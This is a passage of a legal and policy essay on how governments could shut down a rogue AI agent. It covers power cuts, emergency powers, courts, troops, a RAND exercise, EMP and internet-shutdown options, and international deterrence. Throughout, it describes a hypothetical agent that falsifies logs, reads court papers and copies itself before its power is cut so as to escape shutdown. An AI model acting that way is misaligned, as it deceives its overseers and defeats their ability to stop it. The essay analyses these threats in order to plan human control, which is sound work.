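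Finding the agent is hard because, as Axios notes, powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Investigators in Brown's case could start with the firm's bills to find the machines it rents, but the bills might not lead them to computers the agent had accessed with stolen passwords.

Backup power is the best documented of these problems. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. Virginia has had at least two such events, according to a Wall Street Journal report that alchristie reposted in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. In July 2024, about 70 data centres left the grid when a high-voltage line failed. In February 2025, another line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres, which had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, switched to backup supplies at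 once.

Those data centres disconnected automatically when their equipment detected a disturbance, and they would probably do the same if a utility cut the power on purpose. Backup power can also last for days, as it did at data centres affected by a fire at a Virginia substation in 2025, according to bobgottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. An agent that needed only an hour to copy itself could finish well before the backup power ran out.

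Some sites depend less on the grid. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes an expansion that runs on dozens of temporary gas turbines. Officials would need to control the turbines or their fuel to stop a site like that.

A sudden cut could also harm other people. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that unexpectedly losing a very large customer can make the grid less reliable, and that some customers now draw more than a gigawatt each. The Virginia events each involved less than two gigawatts, and the grid operator coped by quickly reducing supply. One of its executives worried about what would happen if the loss were three or five gigawatts. Cutting off a single building should therefore be manageable, but cutting off every data centre in northern Virginia might cause a blackout. Reducing the power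 gradually would be safer for the grid but would warn the agent.

These details support Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals neglect how anyone would carry out an order. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act names a cabinet secretary, but the secretary would still need the data centre's address, a list of the circuits and generators that supply the right machines, and someone at the site willing to cut the power.

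### Emergency orders over electricity

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders without a request, notice or a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this authority as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the American electricity system operates.

The Department of Energy can use this power quickly. The Texas grid operator applied for an order on 24 January 2026 and got one the same day, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic, asked for one on 17 May and got it the next day. The department also uses the power often. Its order numbers for the year had reached 42 by 1 September, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

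Many of these orders concern data centres. In January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued orders that could force data centres to run on their own diesel generators, which Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, called a novel approach. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the department had given PJM and another grid operator this kind of authorisation six times since May. The government can thus take a data centre off the grid within a day, but these orders are meant to prevent blackouts, and the computers keep running on generators.

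Nobody has tested whether the Secretary could use section 202(c) to turn the computers off. The statute applies in wartime and in emergencies caused by sudden demand, shortages or "other causes". It lets the Secretary require temporary connections and the generation and delivery of electricity. The government's lawyers would rely on "other causes". A data centre's lawyers would answer that, apart from war, every cause on the list is a problem with the electricity supply, and that the power to require connections doesn't include the power to forbid them. The data centre's case seems stronger, and it fits with Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), which concludes that the rules never anticipated an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site.

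The Department of Energy (2026) addressed its May order directly to the backup generators as well as to PJM, so it believes it can order the generators to run. It might claim that it can also order them to stay off, but the statute's wording gives that claim little support.

Section 215A, a newer part of the same Act, would help in fewer cases but might suit them better. If the President declares a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid for 15 days at a time. One ground is a malicious electronic attack that is disrupting, or about to disrupt, systems the grid depends on. Brown's agent had broken into utilities, so it might qualify if it was about to cause an outage, but not if it was only stealing from hospitals. Lawyers could also argue over whether software can act maliciously, much as two courts disagreed in Anthropic's cases about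 whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. No president appears to have declared such an emergency.

### Wartime powers over communications

Officials might try to isolate the agent instead of cutting its power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency. The President can also close facilities for "wire communication", which today would include internet cables, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The section also lets the President have equipment removed from those facilities or put a government department in control of them. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

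A president could sign the proclamation within minutes, but carrying it out would take longer because every network company with a line into the building would have to act.

No president has used section 706 to disconnect part of the internet, and two legal questions remain open. It is doubtful that software made by one American company and rented by another creates a "threat of war", at least when no foreign state is behind it. It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication. The cables into it almost certainly do, but a computer running an AI model does much more than carry messages.

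A president who proclaimed an AI agent's thefts a threat of war could use the same proclamation to close any network in the country. Section 706 is therefore a poor tool for acting against one building, even if a court would allow its use.

### Going to court

Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

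The Justice Department, a state attorney general or a hospital that the agent had broken into could sue the firm and ask for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours, and without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. It normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The order could still come too late. Heatmap News notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before anyone disconnected the data centre.

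Judges have already shown some willingness to restrain data centres before a full trial. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) describes a Minnesota court that temporarily blocked construction of a site intended for Google. In May, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked a court to stop the unpermitted gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus data centres in the Memphis area. These were environmental cases that didn't need a same-day ruling, so they offer little evidence of how fast a court would act against a rogue AI. But the Memphis request shows that someone can ask a judge to shut down a data centre's on-site generators, a power that electricity law doesn't clearly give the Energy Secretary.

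A closer precedent is the government's action against Coreflood, a criminal program that had infected a very large number of computers. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled the program and send infected computers a command to stop running it. This worked on computers whose owners didn't know about the infection. But it depended on Coreflood obeying commands, which a rogue agent might not do.

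The law is less clear on whom a court could order to help. An injunction binds the people a plaintiff has sued and anyone knowingly acting with them, which might not include the local utility. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets courts order outsiders to assist, and in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld its use to make a telephone company help the FBI monitor calls. But when a court ordered Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone in 2016, Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way in. A utility ordered to cut off a data centre might also resist.

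### Should a judge have to approve first?

A judge has no product to protect and isn't responsible for stopping the emergency. To get a judge's approval, officials would have to swear to their evidence and specify which machines they wanted to stop, which matters in a shared building because the next rack might belong to a hospital. They would also have to justify keeping the machines off. If the Commerce Department had needed a judge to renew the order against Fable 5, it would have found it harder to keep the system offline without written reasons. The people carrying out an order, such as utility engineers, would also have much less to fear from lawsuits if a court had approved it.

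The main argument against prior approval is the delay, but there are others. The judge may hear only one side and may not be able to tell whether the technical evidence is sound. In Brown's case, the firm could submit logs to the court without knowing that the agent had falsified them. Giving the firm notice could also alert the agent, which might read emailed court papers before any employee did. Officials could avoid this by filing under seal and handing the order to the data centre operator in person.

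Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent in an emergency without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar compromise would work well for pausing an AI system, since a judge who disagreed could have it restarted.

Officials should need approval before destroying a building, except when people are about to die and nothing milder could save them. Getting approval wouldn't cause much delay in a case as slow as Brown's, since a judge can approve a warrant by telephone.

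### When police could enter

The FBI or local police could ask a judge for a warrant to enter a data centre and seize computers used in a crime. They could enter without one if they reasonably believed that people were in immediate danger, as firefighters can enter a burning building. The emergency would justify stopping the danger, but not staying to search the building once the danger had passed.

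Seizing the machines is usually better than destroying them, because it preserves the evidence and the model weights, and a court can order the government to return everything. The officers would still need an engineer who knew which machines to take, because taking the wrong ones could shut down another customer's systems and leave the agent running.

### When troops could take part

Breaking the Posse Comitatus Act's limits on the use of federal troops is a crime, so the armed forces normally help with a domestic emergency in a supporting role. Officials have four main ways to involve them:

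| Route | Who starts it | What troops could do at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Military support to civil authorities | A civilian agency asks, and the Defense Secretary or a delegate approves | Lend engineers, equipment or emergency generators, but generally not search, seize or arrest |
| Immediate response authority | A local commander, when a civil authority asks for help and there is no time to consult superiors | Help save lives or prevent great property damage, without forcing civilians to do anything |
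| Insurrection Act | The President, who must order those responsible to disperse | Enforce the law directly, including by force |
| National Guard under state command | The governor | Whatever state law permits, since the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply |

Even with these limits, military support could be very useful. For example, army engineers could keep a hospital supplied with electricity while police shut down a data centre on the same power line.

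The Insurrection Act gives the President the broadest authority to use troops. He can send them when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or on his own initiative if he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Act would fit fairly well if a data centre's armed guards held off FBI agents who had a warrant. It fits a program badly, because Congress had in mind people who could hear an order to disperse and go home. Even so, a court might not stop the President, because the Supreme Court held in 1827, under a similar law, that the President alone decides whether such an emergency exists.

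Congress has written separate exceptions that let the military help the Justice Department with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it has not written one for AI.

The government might argue instead that the armed forces were defending the country and not enforcing the law, so the Posse Comitatus Act didn't apply. This would be more convincing if the system was attacking military networks than if it was stealing from hospitals. Even in wartime, the President can't take whatever private property he thinks he needs. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. But the ruling came almost eight weeks after the seizure, and by then a rogue AI would probably have been stopped or have escaped.

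### Who pays for a destroyed data centre

Two old Supreme Court cases deal with soldiers who took or destroyed private property in an emergency. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a trader named Manuel Harmony had followed American troops into Mexico during the war of 1846–48. When he wanted to leave the expedition, Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell forced him to continue with his wagons, mules and goods, partly to keep the goods from the enemy. Harmony lost all of this property and sued Mitchell personally. A jury awarded him more than $90,000, a very large sum at the time.

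The Supreme Court upheld the award. It said that an officer may take private property in an emergency only if the danger is "immediate and impending", or the need is so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. Courts must judge this by what the officer reasonably believed at the time, so an honest mistake based on good information is excused. Mitchell lost because the danger to Harmony's goods was not immediate. He had been following orders, but the Court held that a superior's order doesn't excuse an unlawful act.

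By this standard, an officer who wrecked a server room because several hospitals were losing power at that moment would have a good defence, even if the logs turned out to be false. The defence would be weak if the officer did it in the third week of Brown's case without asking a judge.

Mitchell probably wouldn't have to pay today. Since 1988, people who lose property through a federal employee's negligent or wrongful act on the job have generally had to sue the government rather than the employee, and the government is immune from claims over many policy decisions. This is fairer to an officer who has to decide in minutes, but a reckless officer also risks little of their own money.

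*United States v. Caltex* (1952) concerned what the government owes the owner of property it destroys in war. As Japanese troops entered Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil companies' storage terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles it had taken but refused to pay for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal by seven votes to two. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property for public use, but the majority held that this doesn't cover property destroyed in wartime to keep it from an advancing enemy. The dissenters thought the public should pay for destruction that benefited it.

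A government that destroyed a data centre to deny a rogue AI its computers would cite *Caltex*. The owner would reply that the case was about war, but that may not be enough, because in 2023 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning in peacetime. It held that the Constitution did not entitle a Texas woman to compensation after police wrecked her house to catch an armed fugitive, since the damage had been necessary to prevent imminent harm. If the government instead kept the data centre and used it, the owner would have a strong claim to compensation.

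In Brown's case, the likely loser is the colocation operator, which rented out space and did nothing wrong. Its other customers could lose their machines too. Congress could promise in advance to compensate innocent owners, excluding anyone whose carelessness let the agent escape or who refused a lawful order to stop it. That would be fairer than *Caltex* and would give the operator less reason to refuse when an official calls to ask it to switch off a customer.

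## Advising a president during a simulated AI attack

A court order or a police raid might deal with a rogue AI in one data centre. If the system had spread around the world, the decision would probably go to the President. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise in which officials and analysts had to advise an imaginary president in that position. The participants wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted the government could.

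### A committee meeting about a cyberattack

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with different people each time. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion, and nobody played the President.

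Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former heads of agencies or similarly senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth session, which had no analysts. RAND says it invited people from the departments of Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It doesn't mention Homeland Security or Energy, which would have a lot to do in such an attack.

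RAND lists nobody from an AI developer either. Many participants pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector and that the government might need to partner with AI companies to analyse a rogue system quickly. The attack on Hugging Face a year later supports their point, because only OpenAI could have recognised the agents as its own from the start.

In the first turn, participants learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They had not communicated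 with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

### How the advice changed with the suspect

Participants who suspected China considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would stop China from taking advantage elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants preferred a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

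A president could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. A wrong guess in the first turn would have made the right response harder in the second, because the Chinese government would have had little reason to trust Washington.

Participants also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is a stop order, so their advice suggests that an official can sensibly give a stop order before anyone has identified the attacker, unlike an order to bomb a suspected source.

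Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed participants towards aggressive and disruptive measures. That is understandable after 26 deaths, but it means advisers may recommend more force when they know little about the threat.

### The plans and tools they lacked

In every session, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline safely, so they relied on Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some thought robots and vehicles would need physical off switches, in case the attacker had taken over the software. Many of those machines come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate.

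In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for rules of engagement, the instructions on when forces may attack, because the existing ones were not written for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China set up beforehand. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks everyone would use to coordinate.

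Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying infected machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Those opposed had the better argument, because a government that encouraged civilians to destroy machines would be letting anyone who suspected an infection decide when to use force.

Smith and colleagues describe which ideas came up and in how many sessions, but not how many people supported each one or what any group finally recommended to the President. Participants learned in the second turn that an AI was responsible, so the exercise couldn't show whether real advisers would have believed it. The scenario included options prepared by fictional staff, which probably shaped the discussion. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions.

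For these reasons, the exercise is weak evidence of what a president would do. It is better evidence that the government had no plan in 2025, because people who had held senior posts could not identify one.

### A nuclear explosion high above the ground

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined pulse weapons and two other last resorts. He chose measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably use quickly and alone. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world or was about to, and that it threatened the survival of the government or of humanity. He does not say who would authorise any of these measures.

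When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its radiation knocks electrons loose from the air, and their movement in the Earth's magnetic field creates a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The pulse induces high voltages in wires, and longer wires pick up more energy. At its maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which might be enough to destroy small components attached to it.

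Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the pulse's maximum strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, a smaller area than people often imagine. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be better protected than most buildings. The long lines of the electrical grid are more exposed. An AI in a shielded data centre with its own generators could therefore keep running while the surrounding cities and the people trying to fight it lost power. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

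Only the President could order this, as with any other use of nuclear weapons.

### Shutting down the global internet

A shutdown would try to keep copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew those announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
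- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, however, so most lookups would probably work for about another day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cutting physical connections.** Officials could disconnect the biggest internet exchanges and the landing points of undersea cables. The top 10 to 20 exchanges carry a large share of traffic, but there are more than 1,000 in total, plus private cables and satellites.

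Each method would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the infected machines, and they would have to organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services, traffic control and parts of the military would lose connections they depend on, and a long shutdown could kill people.

The President could try to use wartime powers over communications to carry out the American part of a global shutdown, though the legal doubts about cutting off one data centre would apply here too. Three of the American root server operators are part of the federal government, so he could instruct them directly. He has no such power over a network company in Germany or Japan, so a global shutdown would need other governments to give their own orders at almost the same time.

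### Sending one AI after another

The third option is to release specialised software against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the AI was using and take up processing power until the AI had little left. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A hunter would have the advantage that it could run openly in large data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many smaller machines.

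Controlling the hunter would be difficult. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an opponent with no restrictions, but one with more independence might become a second rogue AI. Similarly, an off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards but would also give the rogue AI something to attack.

The legal authority would depend on where the software went. The President can authorize military cyber operations abroad or delegate that power to the Defense Secretary. Inside the United States, the government could ask a judge for an order like the one against the Coreflood program in 2011. But Coreflood's infected computers received one command to stop, and a judge would find it much harder to limit a program that spreads by itself. Officials might not be able to recall such a program, so they should treat releasing it more like an order to destroy than an order to stop.

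Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide. He thinks a more local measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better when officials know where the AI is running. His conclusion also strengthens the case for stopping a system early.

### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a committee led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the committee's members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

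The White House released no official details of the force's powers when it announced the group, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, though the Wall Street Journal and Politico reported on a copy of its charter. The charter directs the force to study risks and advise on changes, including whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also consider how the government could use its existing authority to respond better. None of these accounts describes the force as having authority to shut down a model, cut off electricity or command troops.

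The charter that the Super Intelligence Force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. In November it considered how to get critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

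Michael is building the system that developers will use to warn the government. A system like this might have connected OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face sooner. But Michael also wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a developer might hesitate to tell him about a weakness in its model.

Other agencies have come closer to writing emergency instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents, including shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that work should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. Developers therefore still decide when to restart, a decision OpenAI got wrong when it resumed its tests on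 7 July.

The force could still matter in an emergency because its members include Clayton, who can ask the intelligence agencies who is behind an attack, and Hegseth, who can pass the President's orders to military commanders. But they could do the same through the National Security Council, and nobody has said publicly which body would take charge. If both met during an attack, departments could receive conflicting instructions, as the pilots did on 11 September.

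### Should the head of government decide?

In RAND's scenario, only the President could have made all the necessary choices. Sending the Navy towards Taiwan, asking China for help, protecting the grid and going to court against an American company involve several departments, and none can give orders to the others. A president can also settle disputes between agencies, like the one between the Pentagon and the FAA over the laser at El Paso. The President is elected too, which matters most when an order would kill some people to protect others.

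But voters can punish a bad decision only at the next election, and a president in a final term won't face one. Removing an American president early takes impeachment by the House and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A prime minister can lose a vote of confidence within days, so the same power carries less risk in a parliamentary system.

A president would also depend on advisers, who might be as badly informed as the people around Cheney were on 11 September. A rogue AI could mislead them further by falsifying evidence. If they wrongly blamed China for the attack, the president's authority to order force against the AI would not help.

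Delay is a serious objection to requiring the President's approval for every stop order. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's finding that, after breaking into one computer, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second. The fastest took 27 seconds, whereas RAND's committees talked for two hours. Delay matters less for the extreme measures, which would take time to prepare anyway and would do enough damage to justify a few hours of argument.

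Presidents may have their own reasons to keep a system running. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). A president who had promised to win a race with China might explain away warning signs about the leading American model, as a developer might.

A president could also use the power too readily. A California court has already found that the Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic. A president with special powers over rogue AI could declare an emergency to punish a company he disliked or to shut down networks his opponents used. Secret evidence would make the declaration hard to challenge at the time.

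The President should decide whether to take measures that risk war or would harm many people, but others should be able to pause a system without waiting for him. Before he gives any irreversible order, the intelligence agencies should have to tell him in writing how sure they are that an AI is responsible and what else could explain the evidence. That might take an hour, and it would leave a record for Congress and the courts to examine later.

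## Striking an AI system in another country

Several proposals would have governments sabotage or bomb AI facilities in other countries. Most target people building a dangerous system, not an AI that has already escaped. No treaty in force provides for either kind of attack. A government that attacked without the other country's consent would have to justify it under the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or when the UN Security Council authorises it.

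A rival's threat to wreck a new data centre may deter a government from building it. An escaped AI may not detect the threat or respond to it, and the country whose computers it is using may have done nothing wrong.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the first country to build superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost every mental task, to gain a decisive advantage. They also think everyone would be in danger if that country lost control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the conclusion that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence, so capable countries would threaten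 to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger their survival.

The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a country could escalate in steps:

1. Its spies find out how far the rival project has got.
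2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting a training run so that it fails.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply.
4. It attacks the site physically. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from a think tank, describes strikes on both computing and energy infrastructure.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the later steps never happen. A country that expected to lose a project costing tens of billions of dollars would have a reason to hold back or negotiate. The threat is also easier to believe than one of nuclear war, because the first steps are cheap and kill nobody. In case deterrence fails, they recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

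Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that the proposal in its current form does not meet these conditions. MIRI does not object to coercion as such, since it wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. The strategy paper did single out one development as especially dangerous, AI systems that do AI research by themselves and improve faster than people can follow. But companies already use AI to write much of their code, and two governments could easily disagree about when one of them had crossed that line.

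Even if the line were clear, it would be hard to tell whether a country had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A project that employs thousands of people and uses an enormous amount of electricity can't be hidden completely, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the model inside can do. Better spying would help, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that weak security at AI companies might make deterrence more stable by making spying easier. Weak security would also make it easier for criminals to steal the model weights.

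*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but expects it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Countries would then have no option between a complaint and an act of war.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the plan, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the approach is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that people do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave act, but that they expect norms to adapt. They may be right, but a country that struck before the norms changed would look like an aggressor. A later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), suggests relying less on threats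 and making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict over AI.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could also make an escaped AI more dangerous. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese developer instead, officials in Beijing who expected American sabotage would probably have mistaken the break-in for it, and OpenAI did not yet know enough to correct them.

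### Enforcing a treaty with air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, believes that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will probably die. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, published in Time magazine in March 2023, he called for governments to agree to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, limit the computing power anyone may use, and track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

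By "rogue" he meant a data centre that broke the ban, whether or not the AI inside had escaped human control. His conclusion follows if the alternative is the end of humanity, because a war between two countries would kill fewer people. But a government would have to be very sure of that premise before starting a war over it. A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* objected that he was proposing attacks on countries that had not signed any agreement.

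Researchers at MIRI later turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

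A country that suspected a violation would first give the suspect five days to explain. The complaint could then go to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. If both agreed, the council could order an inspection, and the suspect would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council could also call for sanctions or recommend that members use force.

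But no member would need the Executive Council's permission to attack, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the attacker would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

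One government could therefore judge the violation, order the strike and carry it out. If that government was American or Chinese, it could probably also block a finding against itself, because the council acts by consensus. The draft also lowers the burden of proof by assuming that any unauthorised AI development over its limits aims at superintelligence. An attacker would have to prove that a training run was too big, but not that anyone meant it to be dangerous.

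Scher and colleagues defend spelling this out, arguing that countries are easier to deter when they know the consequences and that written conditions might discourage abuse. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium, and no government has adopted it either.

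The MIRI draft would only sometimes apply to an escaped AI. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and an agent that shuts down hospitals may be far less capable than that. The commentary briefly suggests something that might be more useful in such a case, which is for the United States and China to install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. A switch that only paused the chips would be better, because neither government would have to be certain before using it.

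### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state using that right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Under Chapter VII, the council can authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace. A government can also consent to another country's military action on its own territory.

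The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a project that might become dangerous in a year or two. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike.

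Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These are evidence that states sometimes attack dangerous projects, but not that the attacks were lawful. A new treaty could not solve the legal problem by itself. Its members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not waive the rights of a country that did not join. Under Article 103, the UN Charter also prevails over any conflicting agreement.

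### An attack that no state ordered

The law is harder to apply to an escaped system. Suppose an AI agent that no government controls takes over part of a data centre in Brazil and uses the machines to disable hospitals in Spain, and 30 patients die. The Spanish government wants to know whether it may destroy the data centre.

Spain would first have to show that it had suffered an armed attack. Lawyers usually judge this by the scale and effects of what happened, so 30 deaths would strongly support its claim even though nobody fired a weapon. It is less clear whether something can be an armed attack if no person intended it. In 2003 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because the United States had not shown that some of the incidents were aimed specifically at it.

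Brazil would not be responsible for the attack merely because the computers were there. A state is responsible for the acts of its own officials and of people it directs or controls. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for all the crimes of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had armed and paid them. Brazil's connection to the agent is far weaker than the United States' connection to the Contras. If an American company had built the agent and lost control of it, that alone would not make the United States responsible either.

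Brazil does have a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states, which the ICJ recognised in 1949. Once Spain had sent convincing evidence, Brazil would have to take reasonable steps to stop the agent. If it did nothing, Spain could respond with measures short of force, such as suspending some of its obligations to Brazil.

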